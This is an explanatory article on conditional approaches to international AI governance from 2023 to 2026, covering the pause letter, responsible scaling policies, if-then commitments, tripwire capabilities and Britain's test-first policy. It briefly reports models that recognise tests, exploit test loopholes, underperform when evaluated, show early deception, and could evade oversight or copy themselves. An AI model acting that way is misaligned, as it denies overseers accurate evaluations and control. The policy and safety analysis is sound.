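# Conditional positions on international AI governance, 2023 to 2026

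## The dispute over when to make binding international rules for AI

International AI governance covers the treaties, institutions and informal agreements through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it so far is voluntary commitments and broad principles. Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments have argued over whether and when states should adopt binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Some people want a treaty that stops the development of more powerful models now. Others want no binding international rules. A third group takes a conditional position: binding international rules should take effect when specified evidence of danger appears, and states should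 prepare for that beforehand. The finding or event that sets off the agreed response is called the trigger.

### The two poles of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed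 by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). They included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who later chaired the International AI Safety Report. His research institute announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

Two months after the letter, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They proposed a permanent AI agency that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. In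 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was favourable to the idea but that only member states could create such a body, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023).

The OpenAI leaders did not want to stop AI development. They argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They also wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold, and they placed the systems of the day below it. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries would follow, and the international authority would come last. This sequence already resembles the conditional position, although the three men did not say what evidence would start it.

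Others drafted treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, who favour a treaty, review the proposals made since 2023 in their paper *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). One of the strictest, a text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would cap the computation that anyone in the world may use to train a model and require member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

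Some of those at the opposite end of the dispute thought the danger was imaginary or remote. The investor Marc Andreessen likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic" in an essay described in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in autumn 2023 that the models of the day could neither plan nor really reason. Business Insider quotes him as calling debate about existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design that could rival a cat's ability to learn. LeCun also suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. In PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he compares such rules to regulating aviation before modern airplanes existed.

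*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that bans and pauses are futile because no major power will give up a capability that its adversaries are developing. Thierer added that precaution leads to lost products, higher prices and less of the trial and error through which engineers learn, and that these losses are rarely counted. He believed this had happened with nuclear power and advanced aviation in the United States. He also warned that global controls could create new dangers by provoking hostility between states or by depriving people of technologies that would have made them safer. He allowed that some specific uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition, might need precautionary rules, but he preferred constant communication, professional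 norms and informal agreements between states. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute wrote that "we're already doomed" if the alarm is justified and governments answer it with a nuclear-style agency.

LeCun's objection that rules are premature depends on what the models can do, and part of its factual basis no longer holds, because by 2025 leading systems were performing at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Thierer's objection that rivals will not keep the rules depends on how states behave, and would stand even if everyone agreed that the danger was real. The conditional position answers LeCun's objection fairly directly. It is a much weaker answer to Thierer's, unless the preparation includes some way of checking compliance.

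### Three stances that are easily confused

LeCun's remark is conditional, because he calls the debate premature only until a certain kind of system exists. Someone who holds the conditional position might say nearly the same thing, and so might an official who simply wants to avoid international rules. The two differ in what they do before such a system exists.

Waiting without preparing means postponing rules until the evidence is strong, while doing little to gather that evidence or prepare the rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay action and protect industry. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because nobody is obliged to look for the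 proof. They want regulators to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules. In their comparison, they found substantial room to pursue these goals in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the USA.

The conditional position, strictly speaking, is to prepare now and bind later. A commentary in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes this idea for domestic law in the context of the dispute over a Californian AI safety bill. Companies would have to draw up a plan and test their models regularly, but would face no restrictions unless evidence of dangerous capabilities appeared. The idea is modeled on the if-then commitment, a company's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model acquires a certain capability. If legislators start work only after a model has acquired such a capability, and then need another 24 months, the law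 may come too late. This argument for preparing early is stronger for international rules, because negotiations between countries can take longer. As a rough test of sincerity, the commentary suggests asking anyone who demands evidence first what evidence would be enough.

Others would prohibit development now, until it is shown to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, together with strong public support. This position is also conditional, but its condition ends a prohibition, whereas the condition in the conditional position starts one. The difference matters most during the long period when nobody knows whether development is safe, because only the prohibitionists would ban it during that time.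 The 2023 pause letter falls somewhere between the two positions. Its signatories asked for a pause of only six months, but they also wrote that powerful systems should wait until people could be confident of their effects.

The dispute rests on a disagreement about the burden of proof, which Scholefield and colleagues trace through the literature. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can intervene. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The two rules may well lead to the same decision when evidence is plentiful, but it seldom is for frontier AI.

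### The evidence dilemma

The most widely used description of this shortage of evidence comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a project that governments set up at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Bengio led 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report recommends no policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers will often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists, because AI advances quickly and sometimes unexpectedly. Acting early on weak evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could make mitigation impossible.

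AI risks can emerge in leaps. Student cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. Another leap came after the report's evidence cutoff of 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a model named o3, including a result in abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently, and he had to add a note at the front of the report.

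The writers saw early warning systems as a partial way out of the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The two designs again differ in who bears the burden of proof. The idea of the dilemma spread quickly into policy work, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted it at length.

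### Evaluations and thresholds

Early warning of this sort requires a way of measuring and a threshold. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio cites experiments in which a model sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company responded by raising its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

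According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because being able to answer questions about biology doesn't mean it can help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept something as drastic as a pause. His hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial with non-experts, which would measure what the model adds by comparing participants who had its help with those who did not.

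A threshold is the point at which something has to happen. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability. For instance, a developer must add stronger security and monitoring once its model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons. A compute threshold is a stated amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is classed as having "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 order required reports from developers that used more than 10²⁶, ten times the EU figure. Treaty drafters mostly propose lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of the EU figure.

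Drafters favor thresholds based on computation because it tends to rise with capability and is comparatively easy to detect and count, since it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A model that crosses the threshold deserves scrutiny but is not necessarily dangerous, so the threshold serves only as a first filter. Thresholds also become outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. Two specialists in the field, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, would revise them as often as every couple of months, which few treaty bodies could do.

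### What the second report adds

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that they were publishing interim updates because a yearly report was too slow. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), focused on safeguards and risk management. The next full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It describes the dilemma in much the same way but expresses more concern about the tools meant to ease it.

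They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. In one study they cite, adjusting models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and in experiments some models performed below their ability when under evaluation. This is a more serious problem for any scheme with triggers, because a dangerous capability could exist without setting one off.

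In 2025, meanwhile, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This standard calls for safeguards before tests have shown that a model is dangerous, which moves part of the burden of proof onto the developer. A company can adopt such a cautious standard on its own, but states may find it harder to write into a treaty, since a government that dislikes the result can always ask for another test.

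Bengio and colleagues also warn that competition and poor coordination cause difficulties that "persist even when evidence is available". A firm that delays a release to test it further may lose customers to a less careful one, and governments face a similar choice when they think a rival will not slow down. Agreement between states also has drawbacks, including lost sovereignty and less room to experiment with different rules. Bengio sounded more urgent at the launch. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and points to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. He had already been alarmed enough to sign the pause letter three years before, but the experimental evidence was new.

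### Four questions for any conditional proposal

How much a conditional proposal would commit anyone to depends partly on what it counts as evidence and who judges that evidence. The evidence could be an amount of computation, a test result, an actual accident or a declared consensus among scientists, and the more convincing kinds tend to arrive late. Companies know the most about their own models but have the most to lose from a bad result, while a rival state may not trust a national institute. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

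The response to an alarm might be extra safeguards on a single model or a halt across the world, and if nobody has settled which in advance, governments will have to negotiate it during the alarm. Without tests, inspectors and a way for the parties to verify each other's compliance already in place, preparing now is hard to tell from waiting. In January 2025 Bengio and his co-authors thought that mechanisms built into computer hardware might one day help verify agreements across borders, but no reliable ones existed yet.

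## If-then commitments, from company policies to the Carnegie paper

Companies adopted conditional commitments before governments did. A developer that promises to stop if a model reaches a certain test result has to choose the test, decide who reads the result and prepare the safeguards. The first developers did this only for their own models, and it is much less clear that their arrangements would work between states.

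### The first policies, September 2023

The template came from METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable.

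If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through building a biological weapon, its developer would have to make sure that no user, including its own staff, could get that help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could remove the restrictions. If the developer could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop building models with that ability until its security was good enough. METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. METR added that some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might call for an indefinite pause.

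METR wanted each policy to specify the observations that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections the developer relies on, the tests that would give early warning and the response if protections fall behind. It also wanted developers to explain how outsiders can check that they keep their word, and how they may change the policy. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue. METR acknowledged that this approach works only if the tests are accurate enough. It described the science of such tests as very new and could not promise that they would catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

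Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the framework. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program was at level 1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet reliable enough to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or completed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. It had not yet defined level 4 but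 promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

Anthropic designed its warning tests to trigger before a model reached the dangerous level. It put the margin at a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger at one test could therefore grow only fourfold before the next, which would still leave it short of the dangerous level. This calculation assumes that the tests reveal everything a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities.

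When a model triggered a test, Anthropic would continue training only if the safeguards for the next level were already in place. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test proved too cautious, staff would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A staff member would report quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board had to consult before changing the policy.

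Anthropic (2023) hoped in its announcement that other laboratories would adopt the same standard, starting a "race to the top" in which companies have to solve safety problems before they can build larger models. But it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR suggested a similar clause for developers whose rivals rush ahead. A company could keep scaling once it had tried every other way to prevent the risk, including lobbying hard for regulation, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

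### Conditional promises beside a pause

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had helped METR develop these ideas. People asked him whether he favoured a pause instead, and in *We're Not Ready*, published in October, Karnofsky (2023) answered that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at above 10 per cent if AI capable of this came relatively soon on something like the current path. His ideal pause would be global and backed by regulation. It would cover general improvements in capability, production of the most useful chips and advances in algorithms, and it might last decades.

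Karnofsky was much less sure about the partial pause that campaigning might achieve. Researchers could move to countries without a ban. A ban only on large training runs would let chips and algorithms keep improving, so progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even without international enforcement at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to reverse it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

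The case for company policies was therefore partly that they could unite people with different views on AI. Some people found the risks far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared most about the United States staying ahead. Karnofsky thought that all of them could agree to pause under certain conditions, though few would agree to pause immediately. Once people accepted that a pause needed preparation, they could still revise the conditions.

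The most damaging early objection was that a company can promise conditions that are easy to meet or too vague to fail. A reader named Akash complained under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic's policy left it unclear when the company would pause, for how long, and what would allow it to resume. A defender replied that the commitment to pause was in bold on the second page, followed by a test-based definition of level 3. Another reader found only one clear and specific condition in the same passages, since the others mostly deferred to experts. Critics also pointed out that a company deciding for itself when to end a pause would face the same competitive pressure that had made it scale. Post titles in elifland's (2023) index on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, show the range of opinion, from "RSPs are pauses done right" to "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management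 Done Wrong".

The charge of vagueness was only partly fair to Anthropic, which had given numbers for some of its tests and a procedure for each outcome. But the company itself would judge whether a test had been too cautious, and the people judging would know what it stood to lose from a pause. METR (2024) acknowledged this problem the following March. It thought the right first response to an alarming result would often be to pause and build better tests, but warned that developers might then be under intense pressure to design the new tests to give the desired result. It called for accountable and transparent ways of updating tests and thresholds, and treated this as an unsolved problem. Anthropic's first policy did change a good deal, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a restructured third version from February 2026.

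Other critics feared that governments would accept the policies as sufficient. On 26 October 2023 METR edited its page to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He thought that governments would treat company policies as a minimum if there was strong public support for regulation, and that if there wasn't, including a conditional pause in industry standards would be a clear gain. He did not really address the possibility that the promises themselves would weaken public demand for laws.

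Karnofsky stated at the top of the post that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. At least one reader asked how much this explained his support for the policies over an immediate pause. The interest is a good reason to want someone else to check the thresholds, though it doesn't refute his arguments.

### Scientists and governments take up the idea

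Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) proposed a version for governments in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in the journal Science on 20 May 2024. They wanted policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed. People who disagreed about the speed of AI could therefore support the same law. The co-authors included Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

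"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives company commitments a modest role. It calls on large developers to set out "if-then" commitments promptly, to bridge the time until regulations are complete. Under its proposal, independent experts would scrutinise these commitments, and regulators would use the best of them when writing standards for everyone. Meanwhile, governments would build the capacity to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities. The later proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty builds on this paper.

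Bengio and colleagues asked for more than triggers, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or after further improvement. They therefore wanted large safety margins, and for developers to carry the burden of proof. Like makers of aircraft and medical devices, a developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep risks within limits. Government experts and outside auditors would assess it. These requirements go well beyond METR's scheme, in which development continues until a test gives a warning.

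The day after the paper appeared, the AI summit in Seoul opened with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies that agreed to them, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Before the next summit, in France in early 2025, each was to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text. The strongest commitment is that "in the extreme" companies are "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

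The promise covers development as well as release. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and would itself assess whether it had crossed them. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable risk, and make it possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and left companies outside it free to do as they liked. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025.

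### The Carnegie paper

The fullest account of the idea is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published four months after Seoul by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington where Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar. The commitments it describes combine a promise of safeguards for a given capability with a promise to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready in time. A company can make such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. Karnofsky credits the name to another paper.

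Karnofsky calls the ability that triggers the promise a tripwire capability. In his worked example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests in the notes that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent. The person would probably have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise.

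A developer whose model had this ability could deploy it only in ways that reliably prevented even determined users from getting such advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model, which in practice would probably mean pausing development as soon as the warning signs appeared. Both safeguards were difficult in 2024. Users could get around a model's refusals with patterns of dialogue known as jailbreaks, and anyone who had the weights could undo the refusal training. Karnofsky believed that even the best models of the time were not close to the tripwire.

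Besides a tripwire and safeguards, a commitment needs tests and a way to hold the developer to its word. The ideal test would be the kind of controlled trial that Righetti suggests, with novices who actually tried to make and release a weapon. Nobody could run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes, each less expensive than the last. Participants could do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, or a human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most and supply material for automated tests. The cheapest substitute, and the most common at the time, was a set of questions on chemistry or biology. A good score on these proves little, as Righetti, who commented on the paper in depth before publication, also argues.

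The tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may do better with different instructions, further training or extra tools, so testers have to try hard to bring out its best performance. It may also do well because it has memorised similar tasks, without being able to do new ones. Karnofsky recommends acting when results suggest the tripwire is near, rather than waiting until the model has clearly crossed it.

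He found much of this in the policies that three companies had published by then. OpenAI had defined "high" and "critical" risk, and would stop development at the critical level. Google DeepMind had listed critical capability levels but had not yet said which safeguards each level required, so the "then" half of its commitment was largely undefined. Two of the three companies planned to inform their boards and commission outside audits. Evaluators would try to break the safeguards and would certify them only if those attempts failed.

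Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to be tested in practice before they became law. In the first year or two, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish commitments, and AI safety institutes would advise on where to set the tripwires. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Once practices were mature enough for standards, which could conceivably take about two years, policymakers could base regulations on the practices that had worked. On that timetable, the first regulations could have come around autumn 2026. Until then, he thought it was too early to prescribe specific commitments, although officials could ask companies what their tripwires were. Compared with the Science paper, his plan puts company experiments first and government powers later, which is safe only if the regulations arrive before dangerous capabilities do.

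Karnofsky conceded that if AI developed extremely dangerous capabilities within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be good enough by then to contain them. He described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. Capabilities would also become cheaper to develop over time, which would bring in developers who had made no commitments. Tests would probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability. He thought the method suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small incidents, and risks that nobody had thought of would have no tripwire.

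To deal with uneven enforcement, Karnofsky proposed an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a competitor that ignores them is close to building more capable models. Careful companies might fall behind without the clause, but it also lets a single reckless competitor release all the others from their promises. Karnofsky hoped this was not imminent, because he expected the next generation of leading models to come from a small number of companies that had shown interest in if-then commitments. In the longer run, he wanted wide consensus and strong enforcement.

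### Six tripwires

Most of the existing thresholds came from company documents that gave little explanation of how the companies had chosen them. In December, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six and gave reasons for each:

- advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
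- making professional persuasion, such as election campaigning, dramatically more effective for each dollar spent
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
- automating research and development on AI itself, or dramatically accelerating it

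To qualify as a tripwire, a capability had to be one that might emerge fairly soon and was part of a plausible route to harm. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The necessary safeguards also had to be difficult, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away. He thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was weaker than for some of the others, partly because the same abilities would help defenders find and repair flaws.

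He paired each tripwire with what he called a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should act as if the model probably had it. A precedent was the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to see how easily such weapons might spread.

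The tripwire on AI research covers a danger less concrete than a weapon. A model crosses it if it can do everything that the main research teams at a top AI company do, at a similar total cost, or if it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 by any mechanism. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. Progress might then be so fast that nobody would have time to prepare for the other five dangers, and a lead of a few months could give one company or country vastly more capable models than everyone else. Karnofsky calls these risks speculative and highly debatable.

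One way to test for this capability is to give the model tasks from AI researchers' daily work. Early collections of such tasks, including MLE-bench and RE-bench, existed in 2024. These tasks are an imperfect measure because real research can take months and a large computing budget before anyone can tell whether it was any good. Developers could also track how quickly their models improve overall, which would reveal an acceleration even if the models worked differently from human researchers.

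The first safeguard is security strong enough to keep out well-resourced foreign spies, since a state that stole such a model could catch up at once. The developer would also need a plan for preventing and detecting the models' own attempts to gain power, ideally one that most specialists accepted. Karnofsky adds that a framework for regulation and international coordination could be important, because a race for a self-reinforcing lead might end in violent conflict. A company can buy better security but cannot supply this framework itself, so an if-then commitment on AI research depends on governments in a way that the one on weapons advice does not.

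### A blueprint from academic researchers

Also in September 2024, a group of university researchers reached a similar idea from the debate about evidence in policymaking. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) proposed a blueprint for encouraging innovation while reducing the risks to society. The blueprint "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to candidate policy responses (quoted in Transformer). The conditions could be specific model capabilities or specific harms that had already occurred.

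The blueprint is broader than Karnofsky's scheme, because it addresses public policy from the start and counts actual harm as a trigger, but it is much less specific. Casper and colleagues list its milestones as a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of policy interventions and the blueprint itself. They call these "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", because it is unclear what would count as achieving them and existing reports arguably meet them already. Governments that adopted the milestones could keep studying the issue for years without choosing a single trigger. Anthropic's policy drew similar criticism in 2023, although Anthropic had at least attached procedures to its thresholds. In July 2025, a larger group that included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, returned to the subject in Bommasani,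 Arora and colleagues (2025), *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the paper dealt with how policymakers can expand the evidence base now.

### Which parts are international

Most of the work of an if-then commitment happens within a single company, whose staff run the tests and whose board hears the results. None of this requires a treaty, so companies could start within months. A shared list of dangerous capabilities can apply across countries fairly easily, since a model that helps novices make weapons is dangerous wherever its developer is based.

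Governments took a first step towards such a list on the second day in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the summit in France. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They did not say how much help would be too much, or what they would do if a model gave that much. The United States signed, but China attended the summit in person and did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai had therefore accepted the company commitments, while its government had not joined the equivalent agreement between states.

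Enforcement between countries received much less attention. In a footnote, METR listed treaties, conditional sanctions and friendly pressure on other countries to regulate themselves as possibilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted national institutions able to facilitate international agreements, but their detailed proposals concerned what a government can demand of developers. Karnofsky expected the framework to need regulation and "likely even international coordination", but did not describe how a state would join or what would happen if it cheated. None of them explained how one government could check that a company in a rival country had run its tests honestly, so Thierer's objection that competitors will not keep the rules remained largely unanswered. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked at Seoul for thresholds that would be "interoperable" between institutes,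 companies and countries. Such thresholds would at least let governments compare results, if they trusted whoever had done the testing.

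## The United Kingdom: test first, legislate later

Company commitments leave testing to people who know that a bad result would hurt them. In 2023 the British government set out to provide a tester with less at stake by founding a public institute to examine frontier AI. It said one reason not to legislate yet was that too little was known about the technology, a gap the institute was meant to fill. Three prime ministers from two parties kept to this plan of testing before legislating. By December 2026 the institute's findings could change a prime minister's public position, but Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

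### Sunak's reasons for waiting

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, argued for testing AI before legislating in a speech in London on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He believed in innovation as a matter of principle, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead learn to evaluate models itself. At the time, only the organisations building AI were testing it for safety, and they were competing to build the best models fastest. Sunak did not want the state to rely on their assessments of their own models.

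The speech argued for building capacity and for delaying law, but a government can test models and legislate at the same time. Some laws, such as a duty to report accidents or to give inspectors access, would make testing easier, as Casper and his colleagues later argued. Sunak's question about how to regulate the unknown is a good objection to detailed safety rules, but a much weaker one to a duty of disclosure.

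At Bletchley on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should have a role in testing models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not specify what would happen if a test went badly.

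Under its founding paper, published during the summit, the AI Safety Institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and share information. Its purpose was to keep Britain and the world from being surprised by rapid advances, and to move the debate from speculation towards experiment. According to the paper, the institute was not a regulator, and its evaluations would not certify any system as safe. It could therefore give a warning but had no power to act on one, and passing its tests would not give a model permission to go on sale.

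In February 2024, ministers came closest to explaining when they would legislate, in their response to the consultation on the government's AI white paper. They expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". Before introducing binding measures, they would have to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that existing legal powers were not enough, and that they had found measures aimed closely at the risk. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary promises effectively, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

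A government could in principle find that all these conditions had been met, but they concern the state of policy and the market, and none refers to what a model can do. Ministers also seem to have intended that every condition be met, so a government that preferred to wait needed only one to remain unmet.

### A promised bill and a new name

Labour's promise in 2024 was less conditional. Its manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in softer words. Neither text made legislation conditional on evidence. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would come within the following year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the government then postponed it.

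In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which some 60 countries signed. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Britain's complaint was that the declaration was too weak, but the refusal also put it beside an American administration whose vice-president had used the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

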